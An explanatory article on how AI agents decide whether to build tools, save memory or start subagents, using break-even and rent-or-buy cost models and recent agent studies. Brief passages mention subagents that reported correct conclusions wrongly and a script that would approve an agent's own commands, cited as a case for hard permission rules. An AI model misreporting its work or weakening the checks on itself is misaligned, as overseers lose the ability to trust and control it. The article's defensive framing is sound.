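# How AI agents decide whether to add tools, memory or subagents to themselves

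## What an agent can add to itself, and who makes the choice

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acting, seeing the result and acting again until it has finished the task. It starts with tools, written instructions and perhaps some notes on earlier work, all chosen by its developers and users. Many agents can also add to this equipment as they work. They can write a small program and keep it for reuse, save a note for a later session, or start another agent to take over part of the job. An addition is a tool, memory entry or subagent that an agent gives itself beyond what it started with.

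Additions take resources to make, and some keep using resources for months afterwards, while the benefit depends on how often the agent uses them. Anyone who configures, trains or assesses an agent therefore has reason to check whether it adds only what is worth those resources. But they first need to know which additions the agent itself chose, because in many agents the surrounding software determines what is added before the model produces any output.

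### One task from request to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file or running a shell command. Because the model can only produce text, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

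Models process text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can consider at one time. The prompt grows with each step, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so a long task can fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the record so far with a shorter one.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows a small job through Claude Code, the company's coding harness, with representative token counts. A user asks for a fix to a login fault that gives people an "access refused" error after the site renews their credentials. The request takes 45 tokens, and the window already holds 7,850, including the harness's core instructions (4,200), project instructions that people wrote (1,800) and notes the agent saved in earlier sessions (680). The agent reads three source files and a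 test file, 6,900 tokens in all, and searches the code for one name. It finds that the program cancels the old credential too early, corrects the order, adds a test for the fault, runs the test suite and reports back. The window now holds nearly 20,000 tokens, about a tenth of the example's 200,000-token limit. Anthropic says recent Claude models accept a million.

So far the agent has added nothing to itself. It has read, searched, edited and run tests with tools that the harness supplied. Suppose that, to reproduce the fault, it had written a twenty-line program that logs in, triggers the renewal and requests a protected page, and had saved it in a folder. The agent could then repeat the whole check with one short command instead of composing the steps again each time.

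A saved note helps an agent in later sessions. Suppose the agent learns from a failed test run that the tests need a local Redis database running. Writing this down doesn't help with the current task, because the fact is already in the context window. But according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts with a fresh window and no conversation history. If the note is loaded at the start of the next session, the agent can avoid repeating the failed run.

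The walkthrough includes a subagent. This is a separate model run, with its own context window, that an agent starts for part of its task. The user's follow-up request is about how the site handles session timeouts. The main agent writes a 120-token brief, and the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The main agent is now an orchestrator, an agent that starts subagents and combines their results. Its own window grew by 500 tokens, counting the call that started the subagent. Reading the files directly would have added 6,100. The difference matters because the harness resends the whole prompt at every later step.

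Total token use still rose. The subagent had to load 3,790 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and briefing before opening its first file. The orchestrator also has the subagent's conclusion but not the text behind it, so it may have to open some of the same files before it can edit them.

### Where the boundaries lie

An agent adds nothing to itself by calling a tool that somebody else wrote and registered, even if it fetches the tool's description partway through a task. Claude Code lists the names of outside tools at the start, and the model uses a tool search to fetch their full descriptions only when a task needs them. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, reports that Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, also gives its model a tool for searching the registered tools. An agent makes a tool of its own when it writes something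 it can call later.

One-line commands are harder to classify. The deliberately minimal mini-swe-agent has a single tool, a shell, and does all its reading, searching and editing through commands it writes as needed. Each command is a tiny program, but it remains afterwards only as a line in the conversation. A workable test for whether the agent has added a tool is whether it can run the code again without rewriting it. By this test, a single line saved under a name counts as an added tool, but fifty lines typed straight into the shell do not.

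Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in their survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, counting a change as self-evolution only if the agent retains it, uses it in later work and performs better as a result. The later work can be part of the same task. This definition suits their question of whether an agent has improved, but a count of additions based on it would leave out the failures. For example, it would omit a script that the agent never runs again, even though writing the script used tokens.

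Another of their criteria, which applies here unchanged, distinguishes altering the program under repair from altering the agent that repairs it. The new login test is therefore not an addition to the agent, although the agent wrote it and can run it at will. The script that reproduces the fault is task output if the agent delivers it to the project as part of the fix, but a tool if the agent keeps it for its own use.

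A file of notes counts as memory if the agent will load it or find a pointer to it in a later session. An agent may keep a to-do list or half-finished findings in a scratch file, and Codex has a built-in planning tool for this purpose. These notes serve the current task, as does the summary from compaction. The same note becomes memory once it is in the index that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Instruction files written by people also persist, but Rombaut excludes them from persistent memory because the agent did not add them.

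Many harnesses also call a second model for small services:

- AutoCodeRover, a bug-repair agent, uses an extra model call to turn its search model's free-text tool choices into structured requests, which can add 15 calls to one search.
- Aider, a coding assistant that leaves navigation to the user, sends summaries and the descriptions of code changes to a cheaper model.
- Codex CLI has a "Guardian" model that scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80.

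The Guardian, which Rombaut calls a subagent, is a separate model run that the harness starts at a fixed point. It judges the work without doing any of it. None of these calls is an addition, because the agent never decided to hand over part of its task.

### Temporary and persistent additions

What an agent adds to itself can be temporary, lasting only for the current task, or persistent, remaining for later tasks. Most subagents are temporary, and so is a script in a throwaway folder. The script becomes persistent if the agent stores it as a skill, which is a saved procedure, written as instructions or code, that the agent can load for later tasks. A temporary subagent can also leave persistent notes, because Anthropic lets users give a subagent its own memory directory.

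A temporary addition can use many tokens, but it stops using them when the task ends. A persistent one continues to use them in later sessions. The 680 tokens of notes in the login example load at the start of every session, whether or not they are relevant, which adds up to 68,000 tokens over a hundred sessions. A note can also become outdated when the facts behind it change. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until a person or the model edits or deletes them.

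Mistakes persist as well. Zhou and colleagues warn that retained changes may encode mistaken generalisations from local experience. A wrong conclusion in a scratch file spoils one task, but one saved to memory enters every later session until somebody notices it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, point out that changes to the structure around a model are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model itself. This is clearly true of a single note, which can simply be deleted, but finding the faulty note is harder, and deleting it does not repair the work that relied on it.

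Three kinds of cost follow, on top of the cost of making the addition:

- Assurance cost is the cost of establishing that an addition works and is safe to rely on. Google's *Auto Memory*, an experimental feature of the company's Gemini CLI coding agent, incurs some of it when it parses each proposed skill update and tries it in a dry run before showing it to the user.
- Maintenance cost is the cost of keeping a persistent addition correct, findable and free of duplicates. Claude Code measures the memory index after each write and, near the size limit, reminds the model to shorten it and to merge or drop stale entries.
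- Oversight cost is the human time needed to approve, follow and audit what an addition does. Google's feature holds every draft in an inbox until a person has read it and accepted or discarded it.

An addition pays when its uses together save more than all of this.

### Who makes the choice

Some actions that look like an agent's decisions are automated. In the login example, a code formatter ran after both edits because a user had set up a hook, Anthropic's term for a handler that runs at fixed points whatever the model does. The agent did not freely choose to use a subagent either, since the user's follow-up request told it to.

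Rombaut read the code of 13 open-source agents at fixed versions and tied each claim to a file and line number. He left out Claude Code because its source is not public. Six of the 13 start with a complete tool set that never changes. Two more, SWE-agent and OpenHands, load different tools depending on their configuration and then keep them for the whole attempt. At the other extreme, Codex CLI rebuilds its tool list before every call to the model, but the changes typically come from outside servers or connectors that people set up.

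Harness designers also have a financial reason not to change the tool list. Providers can reuse earlier computation only when a new prompt begins exactly as the last one did, and tool descriptions come near the beginning. Bolin therefore includes changing tools mid-conversation among the events that force an expensive recomputation. If the agent instead runs a script through its existing shell tool, the list doesn't change.

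For the same reason, an agent counted among the 6 in 13 may still be able to make tools. One of the six, mini-swe-agent, has a shell as its only tool, but it can use the shell to write and run any script. Aider, another of the six, gives its model no callable tools, so the model can write a script but cannot call it. Whether an agent can equip itself depends on whether it can run code that it wrote, and the length or stability of its tool list is a poor guide to that.

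Subagents depend more directly on the harness. Five of the 13 agents support starting them explicitly. Codex CLI lets the model decide when to start one and what to assign it, but caps how many levels deep subagents can go and removes the relevant tools at the last level. OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, lets its model pick from a list of specialists whose permissions the harness has already set. The other eight agents have no way to delegate, so the fact that they never do isn't evidence of restraint.

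The agents differ most in how they handle memory. Five of the 13 keep nothing between sessions. In Claude Code, the working model chooses what to save, within a size limit that the harness sets. Anthropic lists four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections, project decisions, and pointers to outside information. The model skips whatever it could work out again from the code, and in some sessions it saves nothing.

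Codex saves memories in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the harness waits until a conversation has been idle long enough, skips short ones, and then has a model extract what looks useful. The model that did the coding has no part in deciding what is kept. Users can change the extraction model and set the harness to skip the process when their usage quota runs low. The feature is off by default, and at launch OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

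Gemini CLI combines the approaches. Its working model can write to a memory file when the user asks it to remember something. Auto Memory runs separately, on sessions that have been idle for three hours and contain at least ten user messages. Google has its extraction agent produce nothing unless the evidence is strong, and a person must approve anything it produces.

In Claude Code, the number of saved notes is thus evidence about the working model's judgement. In Codex, it mostly reflects idle times, quota settings and the extraction model, and in Auto Memory it also depends on the reviewer. A more careful coding model would have little effect on the Codex and Auto Memory processes, but a change to the harness's settings could stop them.

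## Working out whether an addition pays

An addition was worth making if its gains, added up over every use, exceed the overhead it creates regardless of how often the agent uses it. This test is the same whether the working model or the harness makes the choice.

### The break-even count

The first group of costs, F, is the total cost of building the addition, assuring it, and maintaining and overseeing it for as long as the agent keeps it. The net gain per use, g, is what one use saves, minus the cost of running the addition and the expected loss from failures (the chance that a use fails multiplied by what a failure costs). The break-even count, the number of uses needed to recover F, is F/g.

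In this invented example, an agent considers saving a script for a check that it keeps composing from scratch:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Building | $0.40 |
| Testing and review | $1.20 |
| Upkeep and supervision | $0.80 |
| Saving | $0.15 a use |
| Running overhead | $0.01 a use |
| Expected failure loss | $0.02 a use |

F is $2.40 and g is $0.12, so the script breaks even after 20 uses. An agent that counted only the building cost and the running overhead would divide $0.40 by $0.14 and conclude that three uses were enough. If the script then got ten uses, the agent would calculate a profit of $1.00, but the true result would be a loss of $1.20. This mistake is easy to make because the agent builds the script during its own task, while the review and later upkeep happen outside it.

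The rate of use matters as well as the total. Suppose the $0.80 covers eight months of upkeep at $0.10 a month. A script that runs fewer than ten times a year would save less than its upkeep costs, so it would never break even.

Demand for an addition can also end before the addition has made up for the effort of building it. In *Serve Now or Improve Later?*, Wei, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive the latest date to start building, which is the date when demand ends minus both the build time and the time later requests take to make up for that effort. At 2.5 uses a month, the example script needs eight months to do so, so it isn't worth starting in a project with six months left.

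If g is zero or negative, no number of uses makes up for F. In *EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), models wrote skills for a task and then attempted it in a fresh workspace. In one harness, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 100 skills across 101 tasks, and its average score was 88.7% without skills and 87.4% with them. With one run per task, that difference could be chance. Writing the skills and then doing the tasks used about three times as many tokens as doing the tasks directly. More reuse would spread the tokens used for writing over more runs, but it could make up for them only if a run with the skill used fewer tokens or produced a better result than a run without it.

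### Counts from real systems

Researchers have begun to publish break-even counts, and most are low. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through an app's screens step by step. They turned three completed runs of a procedure, such as adding a contact, into a program that repeats it with new inputs. The programs that worked saved at least 94% of the agent's token cost per use and repaid their building cost after 1.4 to 15.5 uses. With the three original runs counted too, the range was 4.4 to 18.7 uses.

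Those figures cover only successful builds, and 9 of the 20 recorded attempts failed. With one model, DeepSeek Flash, the median failed attempt used 1.7 million tokens, compared with 259,000 for the median successful one. Ming and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of one working program as C + (1/p − 1) × C_fail, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, C is the cost of a success and C_fail is the cost of a failure. Suppose half of all attempts fail in the invented example, and a failure costs 6.6 times as much as a success, as it did with DeepSeek Flash. The expected building cost then rises from $0.40 to about $3.03, and the break-even count rises from 20 to 42.

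The same thing happened in a project that compiled skills for robots. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), the median successful attempt cost $6.69, but the total cost was $55 per finished skill.

Published break-even counts don't all include the same costs, so what each one covers needs checking before they are compared. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), reusable programs that check web agents' work break even after a median of 10 or 12 assessments, depending on the model, with a range of 2 to 36, counting only API fees. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an orchestrator recovers the 39,840 tokens used to profile a new model after 28 queries, but this leaves out the orchestrator's own training.

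A system in daily use at Amazon shows how much such counts can omit. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms in a warehouse by following a written procedure. A second model used 800,000 tokens to build a tool for each of the procedure's 44 decision steps. With one of the models that ran the agent, output per alarm then fell from 14,998 tokens to 6,225. If all tokens are counted equally, the tools saved as many tokens as it took to build them after about 90 alarms, and the system has used them for more than 5,000. But the 800,000 tokens don't include the human work. Experts specified the logic for labelling some 16,000 test cases, people reviewed disagreements during a trial alongside the live system, and someone must manually review each corrected tool.

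Whether an addition pays can depend on which resource is measured. In one experiment by Wei and colleagues, building tools cut token use to 0.26 times its level without them, but raised the time that graphics processors were busy to 1.86 times. Those tools would benefit an operator who pays by the token but hurt one who is short of processors. Wei and colleagues count tokens, processor time and memory separately and combine them only at stated prices.

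### When future use is unknown

The break-even count is the number of uses needed to justify an addition, but the agent rarely knows how many uses there will be. Computer scientists study this as the rent-or-buy problem, also called the ski rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski can rent skis at a daily price or buy them once. For an agent, renting means doing the task without the tool and forgoing g each time, and buying means spending F to add the tool.

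A simple rule is to build the tool once the savings missed by working without it equal F, the resources needed to build it. The benchmark is an agent that knows the number of tasks from the start. Both agents use the resources that the tasks require even with the tool, so the comparison covers only avoidable use, which is the savings missed plus F if the agent builds the tool.

If the work stops within 20 tasks, the agent following the rule never builds, and it loses no more than perfect foresight would. If the work continues, it has forgone $2.40 and now pays $2.40 for the tool, a total of $4.80. Perfect foresight would have built at once for $2.40. The rule therefore never costs more than twice the avoidable cost of foresight:

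| Tasks that arrive | Never build | Build at once | Build after 20 tasks | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.60 | $2.40 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| 20 | $2.40 | $2.40 | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| 21 | $2.52 | $2.40 | $4.80 | $2.40 |
| 100 | $12.00 | $2.40 | $4.80 | $2.40 |

Other fixed waiting points have a worse guarantee. An agent that builds after 10 tasks and then meets only one more has spent $3.60 when $1.32 would have been enough. One that waits for 40 tasks can spend $7.20 when $2.40 would have been enough. Karlin, Manasse and McGeoch showed in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* that choosing the moment at random, from a suitable distribution, lowers the expected ratio to about 1.58.

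These guarantees hold for any pattern of demand, because they assume nothing about it. The lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (2020) call such analysis very robust but also very pessimistic. An agent often has some idea of future demand, and Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, show how to use it. Suppose skis cost three days' rent, and there is an 80% chance of skiing for one day and a 20% chance of skiing for five. The cheapest plan is to rent on the first day and buy on the second, because anyone still skiing then will ski for five days in total. This costs 1.6 days' rent on average, against 1.8 for always renting and 3 for buying at once. The average length of 1.8 days would, by itself, suggest never buying.

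Since forecasts can be wrong, Kim and Fan limit how far a forecast can move the buying day. With a break-even count of 20, one setting of their rule allows buying anywhere from day 10 to day 40. The tradeoff is that the total cost can reach just under three times what it would have been with perfect foresight.

An agent's tools don't fit the skier's assumptions that a purchase always succeeds, lasts forever and costs nothing to keep. An attempt to build a tool can use up its budget and produce nothing. A working tool can break when the app or database behind it changes, and the agent must then repair or replace it. Each tool on the agent's list also adds tokens to tasks that don't need it.

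An agent that does a task without a dedicated tool collects examples it can use to build a good one later. This is a reason to wait even when the agent is certain to need the tool again. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) had their system store new cases until it had enough to build a tool. It used three examples to write each tool and three more to check it.

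Finally, deciding whether an addition is worthwhile requires a count of how often the task has come up. An agent in a new session can't tell that it has already done the same job 19 times, so the harness has to keep the count. The harness also has to recognise when two tasks are of the same kind. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a small model matched requests to existing tools with 95% accuracy, but it was choosing among only six clearly different puzzles and exercises.

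Ming and colleagues adapt the rule to some of these conditions. Their system first estimates future use from past use, giving less weight to a short history and capping the estimate at the program's expected life. It proposes a build only if the expected savings exceed the expected cost of building, including failures, plus the cost of listing the program. A separate budget check blocks any build that could take total spending above 125% of what the agent would have spent so far without any programs. This guarantee limits the loss compared with never building, whereas the ski rental guarantee limits it compared with spending under perfect foresight.

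In simulations that combined measured costs with recorded sequences of events, such as edits to Wikipedia, the system cost 17.3% less on average than never building, though slightly more in 3 of 12 conditions. Without the savings estimate, costs rose by 53%. Removing the budget hardly changed the average cost on those sequences, but it raised the worst overspend from 25% to 76% in a wider set of tests. These results cover only model tokens, not human effort or program maintenance.

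### The price of deliberating

Estimating F, g and future use also takes tokens. If an agent spent one cent at each of 200 steps to consider whether to write a tool, it would spend $2.00 in total, nearly the full fixed cost of the script in the example.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the general theory in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their "value of computation" as the expected improvement in a decision from thinking further, minus the value of the resources that thinking uses. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) derives from this the rule that an agent should stop thinking and act when no further computation has a positive value.

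Deliberating about an addition is worth the cost only if it could change the agent's choice. Suppose the script is equally likely to get 10 uses or 40. Building it would lose $1.20 in the first case and gain $2.40 in the second, an average gain of $0.60. If the agent could first learn which case it was in, it would build only in the second, for an average gain of $1.20. Finding out is therefore worth up to $0.60, so a five-cent search of past task records would be worthwhile if it settled the question. If the two possibilities were 30 uses and 40, the agent should build in either case, so the same search would be worth nothing, even though it would reduce the uncertainty.

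Calculating this value exactly is generally intractable, according to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), which describes a common shortcut of valuing each piece of thinking as if the agent had to decide immediately afterwards. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) warns that perfect reasoning about what to think about can take so much computation that it does worse than no such reasoning, while a moderate amount can do better than either. For additions, a moderate amount could mean simply counting repeated tasks and making a fuller estimate only when the count gets near break-even.

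The same test applies to revising an addition. In *SkillRevise* (2026), a model revised its own skills after trial runs on 86 tasks. Allowing one revision added 12 successes to the first draft's total, a second added 4 more, and a third added 2. Whether the third is worth the extra work depends on the value of a success and how often the agent will reuse the skill.

### Applying the rule to memory

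A note that loads at the start of every session is worth adding only if it helps in a large enough share of sessions. Suppose a 40-token note about the test database saves 2,000 tokens whenever the agent runs the tests. Leaving aside the work of writing and checking it, the note saves tokens overall if the agent needs it in more than one session in 50. But suppose an outdated note leads to 10,000 tokens of misdirected work. If the note is wrong more than one time in six when the agent relies on it, it wastes more tokens than it saves on average, and relying on it more often increases the waste.

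*Beyond Heuristics*, a December 2025 framework by Sun, Chen and colleagues, treats such choices as a series of decisions under uncertainty. Most memory systems instead follow fixed rules, such as deleting whatever the agent hasn't used recently. In the framework, one component proposes notes to add and another proposes notes to delete. Each proposal has an estimated long-term value, which is the sum of its expected effects on later work, usually with distant effects counting for less. These effects can include penalties for enlarging the store or for risky deletions. The break-even rule is the special case in which every use is worth the same and later uses count as much as early ones.

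Each proposal also includes an estimate of how uncertain that value is, and a final component weighs the two. The uncertainty estimate makes it possible to tell a note of low value from one of unknown value. A rule based on recent use would delete both, but the framework can veto the deletion of a note of unknown value because the agent may be unable to recover it. The framework applies no such checks to reading, since fetching the wrong note does not alter the store.

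Sun and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge several obstacles. A deletion may cause an error a hundred steps later, which makes its value hard to learn. Scoring every possible change at every step may also be too slow, so they suggest using a fast filter to choose which changes to score, an approach similar to using the value of computation to decide what to compute. Language models are also poor at estimating their own uncertainty. An agent that underestimates it deletes carelessly, while one that overestimates it never shrinks its memory.

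Later work offers ways to measure a memory's value. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a model attempts the same later task with and without one memory while everything else in the context stays fixed, and the difference in reward is the memory's value for that task. The same memory can help with one task and hinder another, so the paper reports its value task by task. It tracks the memory's resource use separately. This method measures g after the fact, but the agent has to forecast g when it writes the memory, before it knows what later tasks will require.

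Relevance is a weak basis for that forecast, because a relevant memory may be redundant, unused or misleading (*Leto*, 2026). *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a plan depends on two facts and the saved note contains one of them. The note is accurate and could improve part of the plan, but the agent falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing, so the note doesn't help. The paper also shows that a pointer to a file can be valuable without containing any of the answer, because it makes the answer easier to find. If the source is stable, a short pointer may be a better choice than a long summary.

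### Applying the rule to subagents

A temporary subagent has to break even on a single task, so the gain on that task must cover all the overhead, including starting the subagent, briefing it and checking its result. The gain can be a faster result, a cleaner context for the orchestrator, or a better answer.

In the login example, the subagent used 3,790 tokens to start up and saved the harness from resending 5,600 at every later step. But providers charge less for resent text. Ming and colleagues record a price of one-fifth of the normal rate for one model and about 3% for another. The subagent would recover its start-up cost after four more steps by the main agent at the first rate, and after about 22 at the second. By this rough estimate, a subagent that starts near the end of a task seldom saves money, although keeping the window uncluttered may still improve the main agent's work.

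Speed has value only if somebody is waiting or a deadline is near. Two subagents that each spend ten minutes on separate questions at the same time finish ten minutes sooner than one agent working through both. Those ten minutes may be worth dollars during an outage, but they may be worth nothing if the work runs overnight.

The value of a subagent also depends on the agent's other tools. In Amazon's warehouse system, subagents originally wrote and ran the code for each step, which kept lengthy data processing out of the main agent's context and allowed several steps to run at once. After the new tools reduced each step's output to a few tokens, the subagents had little left to keep out. Kujanpää and colleagues compared the two designs using the same model and found that letting the main agent call the tools directly cut the median response time by 62%. Accuracy was 99.2% with subagents and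 99.3% without. They had also seen the earlier, code-writing subagents reach the right conclusion and then report it wrongly, and any estimate of a handover's value should allow for such errors. Estimating the gains from the tools and the subagents separately, then adding them up, would have missed that the tools made the subagents unnecessary.

### Costs that resist a price

Most published counts omit assurance and oversight costs, which gives some support to the objection that nobody knows these costs and F is therefore a guess. But some of them can be measured, and those are often larger than the other costs. At $60 an hour, the $1.20 in the example buys little more than one minute of a reviewer's time. Ten minutes costs $10, which the example script would need 83 uses to repay.

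When some costs are uncertain, the agent only needs to know how high they can go before the addition loses money. If the script will be used about 100 times, it will gain $12.00, and after the $0.40 for building, the remaining costs can reach $11.60. They were estimated at $2.00, so they could be more than five times the estimate without changing the decision. With 25 expected uses, the limit is $2.60. Costs more than 30% above the estimate would then cause a loss, so the agent should wait or get a better estimate.

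Reporting a range of payback times shows how much the result depends on assumptions such as token price. *TRACER* (2026), which trains agents to discard tool output they no longer need, gives a payback time of 24 days at one token price and 42 days at a lower one. It also lists what the calculation leaves out, such as integration and maintenance, so readers can consider whether the missing items could plausibly change the answer.

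This reply fails when failures are rare but very expensive. The example script saves $0.14 a use before failures. If a failure costs $50, the script saves money only if it fails less than once in 357 uses. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,070 representative tests without a failure, which would cost more than the few dollars the script is worth. If a failure costs $5,000, the number of tests rises to about 107,000. The expected loss could then be anywhere from almost nothing to many times the saving, and no affordable amount of testing would narrow that range.

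Hard permission rules should replace estimates of expected loss for tools that can delete production data, spend money or send messages outside the organisation, because the harm may be irreversible or fall on people who don't benefit from the tool. They also suit any addition that would weaken the checks on the agent, such as a script that approves the agent's own commands. An estimate of expected loss assumes that those checks work, so it can't justify removing them.

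*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) gives an example of such rules. Before an agent may use a tool that appears during its work, a privileged part of the system classifies the tool and ties it to specific permissions. Each permission covers no more than the job requires, states whether a person must approve the action, and leaves a record for audit. If it is unclear whether a permission applies, the system denies it. A tool that only reads log files would pass these checks easily, and the agent could then use the break-even count to decide whether to build it. A tool that issues refunds would need a person's approval first, however often the agent expected to use it.

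## When agents build their own tools

A break-even count shows when a tool is worth building, but most tool-making systems rely on simpler signals. An agent may build a tool because it finds that no existing one fits, because it keeps repeating a step, or because its prompt urges it to make tools. It may also explore and save whatever works. Some of these signals predict better than others how often the agent will use the tool.

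### What triggers building

The tool-making system that Cai and colleagues first released in 2023 has an early explicit rule for when to make a new tool. A small model called the dispatcher checks whether a stored tool fits each request. If one does, the dispatcher passes the request and the tool to a cheap model. If none does, a more powerful model or a person solves the request, and the case counts towards the number needed to make a new tool. In tests that mixed familiar and new kinds of task, the dispatcher chose correctly between using an existing tool and requesting a new one 96% of the time.

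This rule requires that no existing tool fits and that the same kind of task has come up several times, which filters out one-off requests. But it requires only enough cases to write and test a tool, no matter how much work the tool takes to build. An agent following the rule therefore builds a tool that needs 50 uses to make up for that work just as early as one that needs two.

Tool use is easier to predict in Amazon's warehouse alarm system because its agent follows the same written procedure for every alarm. The developers therefore knew which steps would recur before they had any tools built.

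An exploring agent has much less evidence that a skill will be needed again, because no outside request shows a need for it. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the game Minecraft, works through goals that an automated curriculum proposes and saves its successful programs as skills. *GATE* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Voyager has no step for removing duplicates, so its library can fill up with near-copies.

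### Prompting for tools during a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes only the prompts of mini-SWE-agent, an agent whose only tool is a shell. The opening instructions show the agent how to write a tool in Python and direct it to make at least a simple one for editing files. Under these instructions, a tool doesn't have to be general. After each command, the harness prompts the agent to review its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help.

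An editing tool built by the agent can be useful even though the shell can already edit files. If an agent uses the standard command sed to replace text that isn't in the file, sed changes nothing but still reports success, and the agent may carry on as if it had fixed the fault. The agent's own editing tool prints a warning instead. Another tool decodes library catalogue records from a binary format, which let the agent read the test data for one fault.

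Xia and colleagues tested the prompts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems:

| Model | Solved, original prompts | Solved, tool prompts | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

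With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 24 more problems for about $60 more, or $2.50 per additional solution. That is cheap if a working fix saves a programmer even a few minutes. The comparison is inexact because Xia and colleagues reused published results for the original agent, and some of the difference may come from variation between runs.

They also compared their agent with SWE-agent, whose developers wrote its file viewing and editing tools by hand. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, the agent that made its own tools solved 45.8% and SWE-agent solved 43.6%, both with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

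A smaller experiment added the two prompt changes one at a time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% of 50 problems with the original prompts. With the opening instructions added, it solved 64% and made 2.92 tools per problem. Adding the message after each command raised this to 76% and 3.28 tools. The message accounts for six of the seven extra solutions, although it added only about one tool for every three problems.

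Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads the agent to design tools that better suit the problem. Stopping to review the work may also help regardless of what the agent builds. Testing a message that asks for a review without mentioning tools would distinguish the two explanations. The method also seems to help more on the 50 problems than it does in general, since the same model gained 14 points on them but only 4.8 on the full set.

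With the new prompts, the weakest model, GPT-5-Nano, solved 14% of the 50 problems, down from 44% with the original prompts. It didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Developers should therefore test an instruction to build tools on each model that will receive it.

These tools are temporary, so they don't need maintenance. Xia and colleagues suggest that future work could save the useful ones as skills, which would need maintenance. The tool counts are weak evidence of the models' own judgement, because the prompt requires at least one tool even when the problem doesn't call for it.

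### How often agents reuse their tools

Lu, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) counted both the tools agents built and their reuse in *CUAWright*, a study of agents that operate computers. Many such agents receive a screenshot at every step and reply with clicks and keystrokes. In the CUAWright harness, which has roughly 3,000 lines, every action is a terminal command. The agent sees the command's text output and takes a screenshot only when it needs one. It can still use a command to move the mouse, and it can save notes and programs in a workspace.

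The main test used 105 of the 108 public tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop jobs, with a limit of 300 steps per task. The other three needed servers or software that the test set-up couldn't reliably provide. GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score, which gives credit for the completed parts of a task, was 67.9%, compared with 62.7% in the benchmark's official result. The average cost was $4.37 a task, against $13.90 for the official run, though a price cut accounts for some of the difference. Adding separate planning and checking agents barely changed the partial score.

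GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one code file in 89 of the 105 tasks (84.8%). It saved 776 files in all, an average of nearly nine for each of those 89 tasks. It reused 192 of them (24.7%) within the same task, meaning that the file appeared in at least two separate commands that ran code.

Lu and colleagues describe some of the tools that agents reused. In one task, the agent had to file an expense claim using receipts in a mailbox and charges in a bank account. It wrote an 18-line program that opens an email by its subject and a 12-line program that searches the bank's transactions, and ran the two programs a total of 13 times. In another, the agent had to find and fix the cause of an excessive cloud computing bill. It wrote a 37-line program that clicks a named button on a web page and reused it 15 times.

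A single use doesn't prove that any of the other 584 files was a needless addition. An agent that needs a 30-line program once has to write the 30 lines anyway. Putting them in a file first adds only a few tokens, and if the program fails, the agent can correct one line instead of retyping everything. Saving the file may therefore break even at one use or less.

A single run of a program can also replace many steps. An agent looking for medical records among the files on a desktop wrote a small program that combined 13 images into one labelled sheet. It needed to run the program only once, and could then read the sheet all at once instead of opening each image.

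The counting rule can understate or overstate reuse. A program that processes 50 files in one command counts as used once. A helper that other programs load may never appear in a command, so its uses can go uncounted. But a program that crashes and runs again after a repair counts as reused, even if it does only one job.

A better count would separate files that never ran, files that ran successfully once, and files that ran again on new inputs. Files that never ran are the most likely to be waste, but the published figures combine them with those that ran once. A better count would also record how many steps each file replaced.

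### The file-system test

Lu and colleagues tested how much the workspace contributes by rerunning the tasks with an instruction not to create or change files through commands. GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score fell from 67.9% to 55.5%, and the share of tasks it completed in full fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. The cost rose from about $4.40 to $4.90 a task.

The 12.4-point drop may reflect more than the loss of self-made tools, because the instruction also stopped the agent from writing files for other purposes. Many OSWorld tasks involve changing a document, spreadsheet or settings file, which the agent can normally edit directly with a command. Under the restriction, it had to open the right application and make the change with mouse and keyboard. It also couldn't save notes in its workspace. It could still use code to read files and analyse their contents in memory.

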